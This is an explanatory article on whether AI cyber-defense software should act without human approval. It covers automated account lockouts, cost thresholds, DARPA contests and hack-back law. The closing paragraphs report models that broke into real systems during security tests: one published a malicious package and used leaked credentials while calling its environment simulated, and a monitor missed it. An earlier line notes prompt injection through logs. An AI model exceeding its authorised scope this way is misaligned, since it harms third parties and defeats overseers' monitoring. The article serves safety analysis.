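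Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts, protected it with Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, and simulated an intruder working through several of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that the software disabled all 18 accounts once its confidence level was high enough for it to act. This made the network inaccessible because the disabled accounts included that of the local domain administrator, who manages the others.

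The software's mistake was to disable one account after another without regard to what the organization would have left. Its detection wasn't exactly wrong, since Enriquez had made the activity look like an attack. The network was also tiny. In a company with 10,000 employees, an intruder would have to implicate far more accounts to shut everything down, though locking out the few administrators might be enough. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, warns that attackers can delay the response in this way if customers leave the feature unconfigured. He considers automatic containment most important for organizations with too few security staff, but these are also the least likely to have time to configure it.

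An analyst asked to disable the last working administrator account would probably refuse, and so would software with a rule that protected that account or capped how many accounts it could disable in an hour. Enriquez recommends safeguards like these, which consider an account's privileges and limit the effect on the whole system. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting automatic containment than for requiring approval of every action.

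Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025 in which the software responded correctly but still caused an emergency. An employee fell for a phishing message and typed a password into a malicious website. Within minutes, Microsoft's software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize that these restrictions were automatic. They saw accounts and devices affected across the network, concluded that an intruder was spreading, and called in the organization's security leadership. Further investigation showed that the analysts had been watching the software's containment measures spread.

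Prior approval would have prevented this confusion, because the person who approved the action would have known about it. A prominent notice that the software had acted might have worked just as well, without delaying the response to a stolen password.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic disruption switched on because even a few extra minutes can give an attacker time to do serious damage. The spokesperson added that customers can exclude particular users, devices or addresses, and can reverse any action at any time. Exclusions address part of the criticism, since a company can exempt an emergency administrator account in advance. Reversal is less reassuring, because somebody has to know that the software took the action, which the analysts in 2025 did not, and must still have an account with the authority to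 undo it.

Attackers can also mislead AI agents by planting text in logs or other material the agents read, as PYMNTS's *AI vs AI* describes.

### "Political problems"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is building Cyber Shield, but Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that autonomous defense is ready. His paper *One does not simply defend agentically*, published by the NCSC in September 2026, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems."

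An attacker's AI can usually detect whether its attack code worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, so the AI can keep trying. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts the argument that defenders often can't tell whether their actions worked. If a network is quiet after the defender's software isolates a laptop, the software may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

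Defenders also have to act on the systems they are protecting, where a patch can take down the VPN or a new firewall rule can break something the business needs. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that to some board members, a defensive mistake that took down the company's IT would look much like an attack.

Some decisions in cyber defense are political, and no software can make them for an organization. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples: finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install patches, and getting a firewall change approved when nobody is sure what it will break. Marcus Hutchins similarly complained about departments that meet for days while an intruder is at work. But this complaint is partly an argument against requiring approval, because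 approval is one of the things those departments spend their time on.

Chismon's point about missing signals is strongest for patches and firewall rules, whose side effects may take weeks to appear. It is weaker for the finance laptop, because in the morning the employee can say whether they signed in from abroad at 2:10, and the company will know whether the isolation was justified. That is too late to help in this case, but over a few hundred cases the company would learn how far to trust the software.

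His point about responsibility is also compatible with more autonomy than he seems to want. Somebody should answer for a botched isolation, but that could be the analyst who approved it or the manager who decided in advance that the software may isolate laptops at night and must never touch the payment servers. The manager has more time to think and can consult the finance department, but has to decide without knowing the details of the attack.

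Chismon suggests starting automation with low-risk work, such as having AI summarize threat intelligence for analysts. But he thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on this problem as part of Cyber Shield. Until it is solved, he wants organizations to keep improving their security "the traditional way."

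## Where the two sides part: the cost of mistakes, the value of review and whose systems are touched

### When acting at once pays

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different actions in mind. It may be right to let software isolate a laptop at 2:12 a.m. without human approval, but wrong to let it shut down a hospital's records system that way.

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is genuine. If it is genuine, waiting for approval costs an extra loss *L*, the damage the intruder does in the meantime. If it is a false alarm, acting costs *C*, the disruption to harmless work. On average, waiting costs *pL* and acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting at once is better when

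*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The figures below are invented.

| Case | *C* | *L* | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop at night, nobody on duty | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Same laptop by day, analyst answers in minutes | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Hospital records system | $2 million | $500,000 | 80% |

The same alert about the same laptop can justify isolating it without approval at night but not by day. The detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were right only 8% of the time, would still be accurate enough to act alone at night. Over its 109 alerts, mistaken isolations would cost $50,000, while waiting for approval would cost $450,000. By day, waiting would cost only $18,000, so the company should ask an analyst first.

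*L* includes only the damage added by waiting for approval. The full cost of a ransomware attack overstates *L*, unless approval would have come too late to prevent any of the damage.

The rule also assumes that an attacker can't raise *p* at will. Software can only estimate *p*, and someone who knows which signs trigger the detector can forge them on a healthy machine, much as Enriquez did in the test that locked out all 18 accounts. An attacker who did this would pick the machines with the highest *C*. The rule also applies to each account separately, so it doesn't account for how mistakes add up. An hourly cap on disabled accounts, as suggested earlier, limits this better than a higher threshold.

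### What a reviewer adds

So far the calculation has assumed that the reviewer always judges correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly approves a share *a* of the false alarms. Waiting then costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*aC*, and the threshold becomes

(1 − *a*)*C* / ((1 − *a*)*C* + *L*)

If the hospital's reviewer approves half of the false alarms, the threshold falls from 80% to 67%. If the reviewer approves everything, the threshold falls to zero. On these assumptions, approving everything is worse than having no approval step, because the hospital still suffers every mistaken shutdown and intruders get extra time.

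The best argument against hurried approval is that an analyst with 30 seconds to decide can read little beyond the AI's own summary, and so has hardly any basis for disagreeing with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, West Point, describes a trade-off in which verifying every action removes the speed advantage, but verifying too few lets errors build up unnoticed. The paper treats the right amount of checking as an open problem. Longer explanations from the AI may not help, since the research it reviews found that too much explanation can overload the reader.

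Careful human review catches mistakes that automatic checks miss. For *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of a contest in AI software repair (a different paper from the earlier review of industrial systems with the same short title), Cen Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents patch flaws from the contest. Two people then examined the patches that passed automatic checks. One agent had passing patches for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found that 20 of those flaws still had no correct fix. For the other agent, 26 of 57 flaws with passing patches had no correct fix.

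The checking took two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes for each of the 110 cases. No analyst has that long while an intruder is moving through the network. But a two-minute phone call to the finance employee may reveal information the software can't access. Waiting for approval is worthwhile when the reviewer can learn something new before the damage is done.

### Authority for one action at a time

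If the right answer depends on the action, a company needs to decide for each one. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes recording these decisions in a table with a row for each security workflow. Each row records how independently the AI may take each kind of action, who is accountable for it, and where a person approves or reverses it. It also lists what harm remains possible and what would lead the company to reconsider the decision. Zeltser defines five levels of autonomy, from a person doing all the work to AI acting alone with audits afterward. He suggests requiring approval for high-impact, irreversible actions and leaving low-impact, reversible ones to the AI.

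For the finance laptop, a company might let the software isolate up to five laptops a night but not disable any accounts. The head of the security operations center would answer for mistakes, the on-call analyst could lift an isolation, and the permission would expire after six months. To write this down, somebody would have to check what the tools really do, and might find a setting like Microsoft's "semi," which allows more than its name suggests. The table doesn't restrain the software by itself. As Zeltser says, the company has to enforce each row through the tools' settings or a manual check.

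*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes software with such a restraint built in. A language model investigates an alert but can't act on the network. It has to submit a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checks that the report has the required fields and that the action it requests is on a list people wrote in advance. In the experiments, the only action on the list was blocking a network connection.

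The team ran 18 trials of a simulated attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13, the system blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions, and the intruder got no further than the first machine. In one trial, the model decided that it had not confirmed an attack. In the other four, it wrote an analysis but left out the required report, so the code rejected its answer. The attack then ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. A company using such a system would need someone to receive the rejected answers.

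All 18 trials contained an attack, so they don't measure how often the system would block harmless traffic. The list limits the kinds of action a mistaken or manipulated model can request, but a block aimed at the wrong server would still pass both checks. The team also checked whether each target appeared in the evidence given to the model, but only after the trials. Every block had hit the attacker's server.

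Official guidance also ties the need for human approval to the type of action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with Britain's NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, covers AI agents of all kinds. It advises organizations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to require approval "where the cost of error is high," with system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. According to CyberScoop, the guidance says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

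The Australian agency's separate paper on cyber defense is more permissive in places. It describes AI running several response playbooks at once "at machine speed" while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review. Yet the paper also recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions." Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the advice, taken literally, would apply to all containment. It makes more sense if approving a playbook in advance counts as approval.

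The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations in July to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grows. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wants every organization to be able to shut down its agents in an emergency. A defensive agent's shutdown control needs protection, because an intruder would also want to turn the agent off.

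### Machines that repair code

The longest record of machines defending software unaided comes from two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2016 final of one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines patched programs written for the contest while attacking their rivals' copies. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the machines' methods were too closely tied to the contest's rules to work on ordinary software.

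The scoring forced a trade-off between security and uptime. In every round, a program's score was the product of three factors: whether it was running properly, whether it had resisted attack (2 if no rival had broken in, 1 if one had), and how many rivals the machine had broken into. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so it scored zero for that round. The machine also lost points if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions.

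Suppose *n* rounds remain, the other factors stay at 1, and *p* is the chance that rivals will exploit an unpatched flaw in every remaining round. A working patch earns 2(*n* − 1) points, while leaving the flaw alone earns 2*n* − *np* on average. Patching is therefore better when *p* > 2/*n*, or above 10% with 20 rounds left and above 50% with four. A machine that patched every suspected flaw would have lost points. The condition *p* > 2/*n* is the earlier threshold rule with *C* equal to 2 points and *L* equal to *n* − 2.

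The organizers of DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws in real open-source programs. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per competition task.

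Two sets of percentages are in circulation because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems found 77% of the flaws and patched 61% by the first count, or found 86% and patched 68% by the corrected one. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified," but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

These totals combine the best work of all seven teams, whose accuracy varied greatly. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 32% for the third-placed team and 23% for the fourth. Under the contest's rules, a team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. A company that installed those patches automatically could lose much more.

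The faulty patches in the team's separate test of two agents show why automatic checks miss some errors. Some patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. One made an image library draw the wrong colors along edges, which the library's tests didn't cover. Both agents used a model from early 2025. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is still hard to write tests for everything a program should do.

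Reliability mattered as much as skill. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, while the winner kept running and built much of its lead in the later phases. A failure like that loses points in a contest, but a company that had stopped monitoring its systems because software was handling everything might not notice it for days.

Neither contest tested what worries practitioners most. The 2025 systems submitted patches to a scoring program, so nobody learned what would happen if a business installed them without review on systems its customers were using. The 2016 machines did change running programs, but no business depended on those programs. Neither contest required a machine to contain an intruder moving between accounts and computers, as in the finance laptop example.

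The outages of November 2026 suggest that hurried changes to live systems can take them down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organizations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some of the NSA's systems to "not come back up." The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer, and said AI agents were not the cause.

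None of these accounts suggests that AI installed the patches, so the outages are evidence about rushed patching more than about AI acting without approval. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, who says emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Software that patched without approval could cause more outages if it skipped the same tests, or fewer if it ran them faster than people do.

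Most patches can wait for testing. By one expert's count in the same article, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, about 1.4%. A company can't always tell in advance which flaws those will be, but it can patch the ones already under attack first and take longer to test patches for the rest.

### Other people's computers

All of these actions affect the defender's own systems. Some people also want defenders to break into the attacker's computers, which is known as hacking back. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorization, and it has no exception for victims of an attack. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 that would have let companies hack back to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack, provided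 they notified the FBI first and didn't destroy other people's data. Neither version became law.

The threshold rule shows the problem with letting the company decide whether to counterattack. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counterattack may hit a school or a clinic. The school or clinic then bears *C*, and the company has little reason to count it. A high *p* doesn't help much, because it means only that the attack is real, and the company could be certain of that and still strike the wrong machine.

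The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The law of war still applies to cyber operations in an armed conflict. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, executive orders under the last two presidents encouraged the use of AI in cyber defense but created no new policies or legal authorities for using it in cyber operations.

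They call the wider problem a "control deficit," a growing gap between what AI agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. In their account, the gap sustains itself because operators don't trust agents they can't understand, so organizations delay using them, and officials then lack the experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which pressures defenders to deploy agents before they are ready.

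The argument rests on the team's expertise and reading rather than on measurements, and defenders can break the cycle at least on their own networks. A company can gain experience there by letting an agent only propose containment at first, as Darktrace's customers can. That experience would be much less useful for operations against others, where a defender may never learn whose machine it hit. The West Point researchers also don't insist on human approval for every action. They cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of war without approval, and may avoid errors that people make under stress.

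An agent can also enter someone else's system by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope and said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

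One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company's name matched the fictional target's and the test network could reach it. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

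These were attack exercises, and the models ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and in a simulated repeat two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a defensive agent would stray, but they do show that an agent can be badly wrong about where it is. One of the AI monitors that Anthropic tested on the records missed the Mythos 5 incident after the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's account could make the same mistake.

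A defensive agent could easily repeat Opus 4.7's error. Company networks connect to suppliers, customers and cloud services, whose systems often have similar names, and an agent chasing an intruder might follow them into a supplier's server. Telling the agent to stay on the company's own machines helps only if it can recognize them. The company can set a firmer limit by giving the agent passwords and network access that work only on the company's systems.
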